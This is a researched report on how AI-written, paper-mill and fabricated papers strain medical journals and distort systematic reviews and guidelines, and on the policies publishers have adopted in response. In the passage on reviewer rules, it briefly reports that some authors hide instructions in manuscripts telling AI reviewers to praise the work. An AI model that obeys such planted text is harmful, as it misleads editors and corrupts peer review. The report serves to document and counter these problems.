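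A pharmacology journal's editor reports in *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* that submissions rose from about 120 a year in 2010–2012 to more than 500 from 2022 onwards. Most of that rise therefore came before chatbots. Submissions to an emergency medicine journal fell by 13% in 2025, according to the *JACEP Open Annual Report 2025*.

Roy Perlis, who edits *JAMA+ AI*, reports more submissions, more poor ones and less willingness to review, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Keeping a Human in the Loop* (2026). He also thinks the writing has improved. In Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026), Anna Wexler, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania who edits a bioethics journal, says AI-polished articles "sound better, but the underlying argument isn't quite there", and she finds it disheartening that colleagues submit them. An editor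 can often reject a clumsy paper after a page, but may have to read a fluent one to the end to find the flaw in its argument.

The best attempt to connect AI use with editors' workload comes from a management journal, *Organization Science*. Washington University in St. Louis' *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026) reports that the journal's editors ran 6,957 submissions from five years through the AI detector Pangram, and that submissions had risen 42% since ChatGPT's release. *More Versus Better* (2026), the editors' own paper, describes a growing number of low-quality submissions written with AI. The editors reject most of these, many at the first screening, but still call the burden substantial.

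It is harder to show that AI-written papers delay good ones. *When peer review drags on* cites an average of 243 days from submission to publication in primary care journals, and median times ranging from 35 to 353 days across 57 health policy journals. Neither figure compares publication times before and after 2022.

### How one false trial changes a review

A meta-analysis is a weighted average. Trials with more patients give more precise results, so they count for more. Suppose three real trials test a drug for high blood pressure, and somebody then publishes a fabricated fourth:

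| Trial | Patients | Fall in blood pressure compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Real trial A | 100 | 3 points |
| Real trial B | 100 | 1 point |
| Real trial C | 100 | −1 point (a rise) |
| Fabricated trial | 400 | 6 points |

The real trials average 1 point. With a typical spread of blood pressure between patients, the 95% range runs from −1.3 to 3.3, so the drug may do nothing. With the fabricated trial, the weighted average is (100 × 3 + 100 × 1 − 100 × 1 + 400 × 6) / 700, or about 3.9 points, with a range from 2.4 to 5.3, so the drug now seems to work. A fabricator can get that much weight by making up 400 patients, whom an honest researcher would have to recruit.

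Many reviewers use a different formula, called a random-effects model, which gives large trials less extra weight when results disagree. Here it would give an average of 2.5 and a range from −0.9 to 5.9, which is inconclusive but still much more favourable than the truth. More real trials also reduce the distortion. With 20 of them, each with 100 patients and averaging 1 point, the fabricated trial would raise the simple weighted average only to 1.8.

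Formulaic papers can distort a review even though their data are real. The six papers linking the oxidative balance score to kidney disease all used the same survey, NHANES. If they covered the same people and a reviewer pooled them as independent studies, the 95% range would shrink to about 40% of its proper width, and a doubtful link would look well established.

The GRADE Working Group's *Do You Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) warns that many such papers appear in indexed journals, so literature searches will now find them alongside sound ones. It advises reviewers to watch for formulaic titles, implausibly large effects, and a lack of preregistration or correction for multiple tests.

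### From retracted trials to guidelines

*Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a *BMJ* study known as VITALITY, measured how far bad trials spread. The researchers started with 1,330 randomised trials that journals had retracted by November 2024. They searched Google Scholar and Scopus for systematic reviews that had pooled any of these trials, and found 847, containing 4,095 meta-analyses. They reproduced 3,902 of the original results, then recalculated each one without the retracted trials.

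| Effect of removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Statistical significance gained or lost | 16.0% |
| Size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |
| Direction of the effect reversed | 8.4% |
| Both direction and significance changed | 3.9% |

These percentages account for the same trial appearing in several analyses. The typical meta-analysis contained only one retracted trial, but in 5% of meta-analyses every trial had been retracted, leaving no evidence. Small meta-analyses changed most, as in the blood pressure example. Analyses of side effects were more likely to reverse direction than analyses of benefits (11.6% against 8.0%), probably because side effects are rarer and fewer trials report them.

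Xu and colleagues then identified the 68 most seriously affected reviews and found 157 guideline documents, including consensus and position statements, that had used them.

Most of these trials have nothing to do with chatbots. Nearly a third date from 2010 or earlier, and Retraction Watch's database lists only 172 of the 1,330 (12.9%) as coming from paper mills. The study still shows what happens to false trials once journals publish them, however they were written.

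Xu and colleagues also say that a retracted trial affects about three systematic reviews on average, but this average covers only the 312 trials that at least one review pooled. Across all 1,330 retracted trials, the average is about 0.6.

The study could also understate the problem, because it covers only retracted trials. *Beyond retractions*, a commentary on the study, calls these the tip of a much larger iceberg. The share of false trials that journals never retract is unknown.

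Retraction repairs little of the damage. Journals took a median of 21 months to retract the trials, and 523 of the 847 reviews came out before any of their trials had been retracted. The other 324 came out after at least one retraction, so the reviewers could have found a notice but evidently missed or ignored it. Reviewers later corrected only 5% of the affected reviews, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*.

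An earlier study by Avenell and colleagues, quoted in *Does identification of misconduct in studies affect medical guidelines?*, followed one group's discredited trials. They judged that the findings of 13 guidelines and reviews would probably change without those trials. By 2018 only one of the 68 publications they examined seemed to have been reassessed.

Reviewers can do better if they check trials before pooling them. Cochrane reviewers studying ivermectin, a parasite drug that some doctors promoted for COVID, checked each trial's registration, ethics approval and authors, and whether its results were plausible. They excluded more than 40% of the candidate trials in their first update and found no clear effect on deaths in the rest. In October 2025 Cochrane endorsed INSPECT-SR, a list of 21 such checks, though they take a lot of work.

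False references have reached systematic reviews too. Topaz told ThePrint (*1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation*, 2026) that some of the nonexistent works cited in the urology paper with 18 false references now appear in reviews that inform care. A nonexistent trial can lend false support to a sentence, but it has no results to pool, so it can't change an average unless somebody invents its numbers as well.

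### What chatbots do with bad papers

Doctors and patients increasingly ask a chatbot instead of reading a review. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on retracted clinical trials. None reliably recognised or left out the retracted ones. ChatGPT-5 did best, with 8 of 15 correct, and three tools built for searching scientific literature had no fully correct results. When asked for an overview of a topic, several tools included retracted trials without a warning in more than 40% of cases.

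In a separate test, the medical search tool OpenEvidence gave good overviews but was fully accurate about retracted trials in only 2 of 13 cases. All 47 of its references had proved genuine in the test on childhood surgery. A doctor who confirms that a cited paper exists can therefore still be relying on one that its journal has retracted.

Older models did no better. The AI Incident Database describes a study in which GPT-4o answered questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. It referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. In another study, GPT-4o mini assessed 217 retracted or low-quality papers and never mentioned a retraction or any other concern. All of these models are at least a year old, and newer ones that search the web may do better.

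Chatbots also repeat invented findings that no journal has published. In early 2024 a team led by Almira Thunström at the University of Gothenburg posted two fake studies on a preprint server about "bixonimania", a skin condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (Kumar, 2026) reports that every major chatbot accepted the disease as real. Chatbots are easily fooled by an invented disease name because no genuine research on it exists to contradict the fake studies. A false claim about a common drug would have to compete with hundreds of real papers.

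### Has anyone been hurt?

Most bad papers probably never affect a patient's treatment. Of the 1,330 retracted trials in the VITALITY study, 1,018 never entered a meta-analysis. Where reviewers did pool the others, removing them left statistical significance unchanged in 84% of cases. Few mass-produced papers are randomised trials, the type most likely to influence treatment. Letters contain no results to pool. Many guideline panels rate evidence with GRADE, which normally gives observational studies, such as those based on NHANES, a low starting grade.

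A guideline can also cite a distorted review without giving worse advice. One review in the VITALITY study compared two drugs against nausea after surgery. The difference was statistically significant across all 19 trials but disappeared when Xu and colleagues kept only the three unretracted ones. The guideline that cited the review had not used this result.

A less reassuring case is a 2019 Canadian guideline on infertility, which advised against offering one type of fertility drug alone because it seemed no better than the standard one. The guideline relied on a review of four trials, one of which has since been retracted. Without that trial, the drug produced an average of 0.2 more mature egg follicles than the standard one. That difference might have been too small to change the advice, and a follicle count is a poor guide to whether a couple will have a baby.

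No study appears to have traced an injury to a patient back to an AI-written paper, but this is weak evidence that none has happened. Xu and colleagues measured changes in pooled results, not in patients' health. A patient who receives a slightly worse drug because of a distorted guideline has no way of knowing. To detect the harm, researchers would have to compare large numbers of patients treated before and after the guideline was corrected.

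It may also be too early to see harm by this route. A trial fabricated with ChatGPT could hardly have appeared before 2023, and retractions of trials took a median of 21 months, so the VITALITY search in November 2024 would have found few such trials. Chatbots can shorten the route, because they may give a doctor an answer based on a new paper before any reviewer or guideline panel has assessed it.

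## What are journals and publishers doing, and does it work?

Most journals have responded to AI by asking authors to declare its use, but few authors do. Some publishers now also refuse certain kinds of dataset paper. These rules have sharply cut submissions at one large publisher, but they probably also keep out some sound research.

### Asking authors to declare AI use

The ICMJE rules require authors to describe their AI use and forbid them to cite AI output as a primary source. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* advises editors to ask authors about AI use and to stay alert to the possibility that some will not admit it.

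The JAMA Network, the American Medical Association's group of journals, went further in August 2026. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) confirms that the new policy prohibits some uses of AI outright. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), a summary that its author prepared with AI help, gives the details:

| Use of AI | JAMA Network rule |
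|---|---|
| Checking grammar and spelling | Allowed without a declaration |
| Preparing the manuscript, translating, searching the literature | Allowed if the authors declare it |
| Research methods and graphs of results | Allowed if the authors describe it in the methods or the figure legend |
| Generating or formatting references | Banned |
| Writing opinion pieces, letters or online comments | Banned |
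| Creating or altering clinical images | Banned unless it is part of the research method |
| Answering reviewers and editors | Banned |

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, estimate that AI-written text increased about as fast in journals with an AI policy as in those without one. They classified the policies of 5,114 leading journals in all subjects and estimated how much AI-written text appeared in 5.2 million papers from these journals between 2021 and mid-2025. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required authors to declare AI use, 27 banned it, 2 allowed it without a declaration and 1,529 had no policy.

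This is limited evidence that the policies failed. He and Bu did not know when each journal had introduced its policy, so some may have been too new to affect the papers. Almost all the policies also allow AI for writing and editing, so there is little reason to expect them to reduce its use. A fairer test is whether authors declare their AI use.

By that test the rules have done badly. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found a declaration of AI use in only 76, about 0.1%. They counted declarations in the methods and acknowledgements, so they would have missed any made only in a cover letter. The rate rose to 0.43% in early 2025. About two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with an AI policy. Since about 70% of all journals had one, authors seem to have been no more likely to declare AI use where a journal required it, although this comparison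 ignores differences in journal size.

Authors declare AI use more often when a submission form asks them directly. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, covers 82,829 manuscripts sent to 13 JAMA Network journals between September 2023 and May 2025. Authors declared AI use in 2.7% of them, with the share rising from 1.6% in the first month to 4.2% in the last. Half of the declared uses were for language and editing, 11.8% for data analysis and 8.2% for drafting. The BMJ's journals had a rate of 5.7%, according to Awesome Capital (2026), a blog that summarises two research letters in *JAMA*. By comparison, about half or more of all abstracts from 2025 showed signs of LLM help.

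Two groups have compared declarations of AI use with the results of AI-text detectors. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* reports that a detector flagged 195 articles in *JAMA Network Open*, only six of which (3.1%) included a declaration that an LLM was used for the writing. Some flags must have been false, since the detector also flagged up to 2.2% of articles per month before chatbots were popular. But even if a third of the 195 were false alarms, only about 5% of the rest would have had a declaration.

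The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) did better, but fewer than 25% of authors declared AI use when they submitted, even though it requires them to, according to a *Nature* report quoted in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025).

Confusion about the rules explains some of this silence, and fear probably explains more. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) suggests that readers who learn only that an author used AI may think less of the work before they can find out how carefully the author checked it. Editors in the *Stroke* contest did think less of essays they believed to be AI-written, and marked them down. An author who declares AI use therefore risks a harsher review, while one who stays silent risks very little, because nobody can prove that an LLM polished a paragraph.

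The JAMA Network's ban on AI-written letters has the same weakness. Perlis and colleagues found that the odds of declared AI use were 1.63 times as high for letters as for reports of original research. Someone who wrote a letter with a chatbot can no longer submit it if they admit this, but can still submit it and say nothing. The ban does give editors a clear reason to reject a letter when they find other evidence of AI use, such as a false reference or an author with 80 letters in a year.

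Rules for reviewers have had a brief effect at best. In late 2023 the AACR banned reviewers from using AI. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran the AACR's reviews through an AI-text detector and found that the number flagged fell from 46 to 34 that quarter, then started rising again. They describe the drop as more than half, but their counts show a drop of about 26%. In 2024 the detector flagged 4.8% of reviews. Some authors now hide instructions in their manuscripts for AI reviewers to praise the work, and Retraction Watch reports that one publisher has retracted a paper for this.

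### Refusing dataset papers

Frontiers requires what it calls external validation for papers based on simple queries of public data. According to its account, *Cutting through fast-churn science* (2025), an author who finds a link in a public dataset must confirm it with a new experiment or with extra data from the author's own institution, neither of which an LLM can produce from a downloaded dataset. Otherwise the editorial office rejects the paper without review. Frontiers applied the rule to Mendelian randomization papers on health datasets in July 2024 and tightened its policy on NHANES papers in the same way in May 2025. The rule now covers every paper based on simple queries of public data.

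Submissions of Mendelian randomization papers to Frontiers fell by 61% in the first month and by more than 70% by September 2025. By then the publisher had rejected 5,513 of these papers and 1,382 papers based on NHANES. These are the publisher's own figures, but such a large and sudden fall is hard to explain except as a result of its measures.

The figures don't show where the manuscripts went, and authors may have sent them to other journals. Journals as a whole still published more than twice as many NHANES papers in 2025 as in 2022.

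PLOS, a non-profit publisher, relies more on its editors' judgement. Its staff and academic editors check each paper that uses a public health database against common standards for the research question and the age of the data. Anyone submitting an observational study must also include a STROBE checklist, which lists what the report should contain. PLOS says it wants to stop researchers from searching data for any significant result and from dividing one study into several papers.

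The editor-in-chief of *PLOS One* said that the journal's rejection rate for such papers had risen from 40% to 94% (Ide and Nakayama, 2026, *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*). To get one paper accepted, an author would need about 1.7 submissions on average at the old rate and about 17 at the new one. If every journal rejected such papers at the new rate, mass production would no longer be worthwhile for most authors.

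Ide and Nakayama, two public health researchers in Japan, doubt that such a high rejection rate is desirable. Whether they are right depends on how many of the manuscripts are good, which nobody has measured. If 10 in every 100 deserve publication, a journal that accepts 6 rejects at least 4 good ones, but if only 3 do, it publishes at least 3 poor ones. There is some evidence from the depression papers, where nearly half of the published links survived the strict correction by Suchak and colleagues, but those papers had already passed peer review and may not be typical of submissions.

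A rule like Frontiers' hurts honest users of open data most. A student without a laboratory, or a doctor at a hospital with no research database, may have a good question but no way to collect new data. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* points out that free datasets have given young researchers in poorer countries their first chance to do independent work without expensive fieldwork. Requiring extra data takes much of that chance away.

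The rule may also push dishonest authors to do something worse and invent data. Reviewers can rerun an NHANES analysis, but nobody outside a hospital can easily check a table of 200 local patients, so a paper mill that has to add such a table has an incentive to make it up. No one has tested whether mills have done this in response to the rule.

The *Journal of Global Health* still considers dataset papers but asks their authors to declare five things:

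1. Every paper that each co-author has published from a large public dataset in the past three years.
2. What makes the study original.
3. All other studies of a similar question in the same dataset, and where the manuscript cites them.
4. How the authors allowed for multiple tests.
5. How far they used chatbots, and for which parts of the paper.

The first item would expose an author with dozens of template papers, and the third should catch many redundant ones. The journal treats papers that merely rearrange published Global Burden of Disease estimates as duplicates and won't consider them. Its editors concede that the approach assumes honest authors. A chatbot can also fill in the form, so the declarations are useful mainly when an editor checks them.

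### Screening manuscripts before review

Frontiers' AIRA software checks more than ten features of a manuscript for signs of a paper mill, and a team of over 60 integrity specialists examines what it flags. Frontiers also uses detection tools from two outside companies. It has not published how often the flags are wrong.

*Sustainable Approaches to Upholding High Integrity Standards*, by Hoch and Chenette, provides better evidence from *PLOS One*. It describes 50 large cases that the journal detected between 2021 and 2024. Each involved a group of connected manuscripts, and together they covered more than 7,000 submissions and published papers. The problems included suspected paper mills (21 cases), authorship (11) and peer review (26), and some cases involved more than one of these. An editor who reads manuscripts one at a time would probably miss many of the connections between them.

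| | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cases detected | 2 | – | 25 |
| Manuscripts and papers in those cases | 214 | – | 4,310 |
| Published papers affected | – | 530 | 427 |
| Suspect submissions flagged per affected published paper | – | 0.70 | 9.09 |
| Submissions rejected without review | 13% | – | 27% |

The second-to-last row shows that, of the suspect papers the journal knows about, it now catches most before publication. That ratio would also rise if paper mills sent more manuscripts, and it excludes papers the journal failed to detect. The fall from 530 to 427 published papers is more convincing because it happened while the number of suspect manuscripts was growing. Hoch and Chenette work for PLOS, and Chenette edits the journal.

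Screening has not reduced editors' workload at *PLOS One*. The journal received 40,548 submissions in 2021 and 59,425 in 2024. It rejected about three times as many manuscripts without review in 2024 as in 2021, but the number left for editors to handle still rose 22%, from about 35,400 to about 43,300.

AI-text detectors are a weaker basis for rejection because they cannot tell generated text from edited text. Evanko and Di Natale ran one on 46,500 abstracts submitted to ten AACR journals. It flagged 23% of the abstracts from 2024 but 0.22% of those received before ChatGPT, so it very rarely flagged human text. The AACR's editors were considerably more likely to reject manuscripts with AI-written text without sending them for review, wherever the authors worked. This may be because weak papers are more often written with chatbots or because editors dislike the style, and the analysis cannot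 separate the two.

Software can also search for the paper-mill wording that Scancar's model learned to recognise. *AI for detecting paper mill papers*, a *BMJ* editorial (Candal-Pedreira and Ruano-Ravina, 2026), calls that model an important step towards better research integrity. But about three in ten of the model's flags are likely to be wrong, so a journal would need people to check each one, as Frontiers does with its own flags.

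False references should be the easiest problem to catch automatically, because Topaz's team has already shown that software can check references by the million. The JAMA Network has banned AI-made references, but an author who breaks the ban by accident, as Topaz nearly did, will be caught only if somebody looks the references up.

### After publication

Retraction is slow even when the fault is easy to check. The editorial with false references in an education journal came out in May, and the publisher retracted it on 12 November, according to Retraction Watch, although anyone could have checked the references in an afternoon. Clinical trials, where a fault is much harder to prove, typically took nearly two years to retract.

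Suchak and colleagues cite a study of articles criticised on PubPeer. It found that journals issued no correction in most cases, even when the critics had identified a serious problem.

Publishers can save time by investigating connected papers together, as *PLOS One* does and Wiley did with the Hindawi papers. One investigation can then justify many retractions. But an honest paper may share a reviewer or co-author with the fraudulent ones, so editors still have to look at each paper before they retract it.

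Preprint servers have taken blunter measures. arXiv limits each person to two manuscripts a month, which stops one person from posting 50 papers at once, but a mill can spread them over 25 customers. OSF Preprints, a server for all subjects, announced in October 2025 that it would suspend operations indefinitely. Ide and Nakayama report that one reason it gave was the rising volume of AI-generated content and paper-mill activity.

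The closure also undermines an idea Ide and Nakayama discuss, that journals could require authors to post a preprint when they submit, as *eLife* once did. Authors' names would then stay publicly attached to poor work even if the journal rejected it. This only works if preprint servers can handle the extra manuscripts.

### Making bad papers harder to publish

In *More science friction for less science fiction* (2025), Jennifer Byrne, a paper mill researcher in Sydney, and Stefan Stender, a clinical biochemist in Copenhagen, argue that journals should put obstacles in the way of low-value papers during peer review. Software and LLMs have removed most of the effort, or "friction", from writing a formulaic paper. When authors can write a paper in a day, peer review becomes the slowest step, and the supply of reviewers limits how many papers are published. They say stricter requirements for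 manuscripts are not enough on their own, because authors and mills adapt to them.

The obstacles must also hinder bad papers more than good ones. A longer form slows everybody equally, but a ready-made rejection letter takes an editor seconds to send and affects only the papers it describes. Suchak and colleagues published one for NHANES papers, adapted from a letter that Stender and others had written for Mendelian randomization. It tells authors that such studies are now very easy to do, that many come from paper mills that change only the variables, and that they add little or nothing of value.

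In *Meeting the challenges posed by mass-produced manuscripts and click-data science*, Richardson and Spick (2025) also want editors to reject these papers at submission. They note that the papers often use real data and appropriate statistics, so a reviewer who checks only for errors may find none.

The table combines the main recommendations of Suchak and colleagues and of Byrne and Stender.

| Recommendation | Has anyone adopted it? |
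|---|---|
| Reject formulaic dataset papers without review | Yes, Frontiers and *PLOS One* |
| Use in-house statistical reviewers | Yes, some journals |
| Correct for multiple tests | Partly: the *Journal of Global Health* makes authors explain how they did it |
| Analyse the whole dataset or justify using part of it | Not in the rules that Frontiers and PLOS announced |
| Share warnings about sudden surges between publishers | Frontiers says it does |
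| Give each data user a traceable number | UK Biobank does, NHANES does not |
| Retract or publish warnings promptly | Rarely |
| Stop rewarding the number of papers | Small steps, such as the new residency application form |

The traceable project number is the most ambitious idea, because it would help with unreported tests, a problem editors can't solve alone. Researchers would have to register a project before downloading data and quote its number in every paper. An editor could then see whether they had asked the question in advance and how many papers the project had produced.

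The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), which runs NHANES, has not announced any plans for a free registration number. In its response to the surge, NCHS (2026) cites a 2018 law that requires federal agencies to make their data public by default, and it places responsibility for sound analysis on researchers and the institutions that publish them. A free registration number would arguably still leave the data public.

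NCHS has given editors a list of technical points to check. NHANES staff examine people in selected areas, not a random sample of the whole country, so researchers must use survey weights and allow for the grouping of participants. Those who ignore the grouping will overestimate the precision of their results and may report a difference that isn't there. These checks catch careless analysis but not selective reporting, and NCHS notes that its list does not cover whether the research question is worth asking.

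Experience with other datasets suggests that controlling access would help less than its supporters hope. Papers using UK Biobank, CHARLS and MIMIC have multiplied about as fast as those using NHANES, although researchers need approval or credentials to use the data. Stricter limits might work better. Ide and Nakayama describe two Japanese internet surveys whose organisers invite collaborators to use the data but do not release them openly. This makes it harder for outsiders to check the results.

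Byrne and Stender also expect authors to move to another dataset once they have exhausted one. A rule that covers only NHANES will therefore always lag behind them, so Frontiers had good reason to extend its rule to all public data.

### Who pays for a rejection

Every measure that works reduces the number of papers a publisher accepts, and open-access publishers lose income as a result because they earn a fee on each accepted paper. Frontiers rejected 6,895 dataset papers under its new rules. If it would otherwise have accepted a third of them, at an assumed fee of $2,000 each, the rules cost it about $4.6 million in fees, plus the salaries of the people who did the screening.

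Some evidence supports the suspicion that author fees make journals less strict. He and Bu found that AI-written text grew faster in journals where at least half the articles are open access, and suggest that quick review and dependence on author fees may be part of the reason. But these journals may also attract more authors who use LLMs because they write in a second language. Frontiers published 22% of the 341 formulaic NHANES papers that Suchak and colleagues found, more than any other publisher family they listed, but two Springer Nature families, BioMed Central and Springer, together published 31%.

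Frontiers replies that adequate checks for redundant papers did not exist in 2024, and that the redundant NHANES papers critics have listed predate its current policy and would fail it now. Its research integrity manager, Simone Ragavooloo, says the trend goes beyond paper mills and probably includes well-meaning authors in a system that values output. The publisher also warns against blaming AI itself for redundancy.

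The reply is partly fair, because Frontiers acted before most of its competitors and at some cost to itself. But it was slow to deal with NHANES papers. It recognised the problem with Mendelian randomization in July 2024 but did not apply the full rule to NHANES papers until May 2025, although both kinds of paper come from the same sort of template and its journals were receiving hundreds of NHANES manuscripts a month by November 2024.

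Publishers also have a financial reason to be strict, since a journal with a bad name loses authors. Wiley had to close 19 Hindawi journals. Journals with no reputation to protect have little reason to worry about this. In October 2025 a mathematics education researcher, tired of invitations from journals outside the field, sent the *Clinical Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology* a deliberately nonsensical manuscript, written entirely by ChatGPT, about pregnant women who crave prime numbers. The journal published it, as the researcher later described in Retraction Watch.

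Charging for submission instead of acceptance would remove the conflict of interest, because a journal would earn the same whether it accepted or rejected a paper. A journal that accepts one paper in four and charges $2,000 for each could earn the same total by charging $500 for every submission. Mass producers would have to pay for every attempt, but honest authors would also pay for rejected papers, and those without a grant could least afford it.
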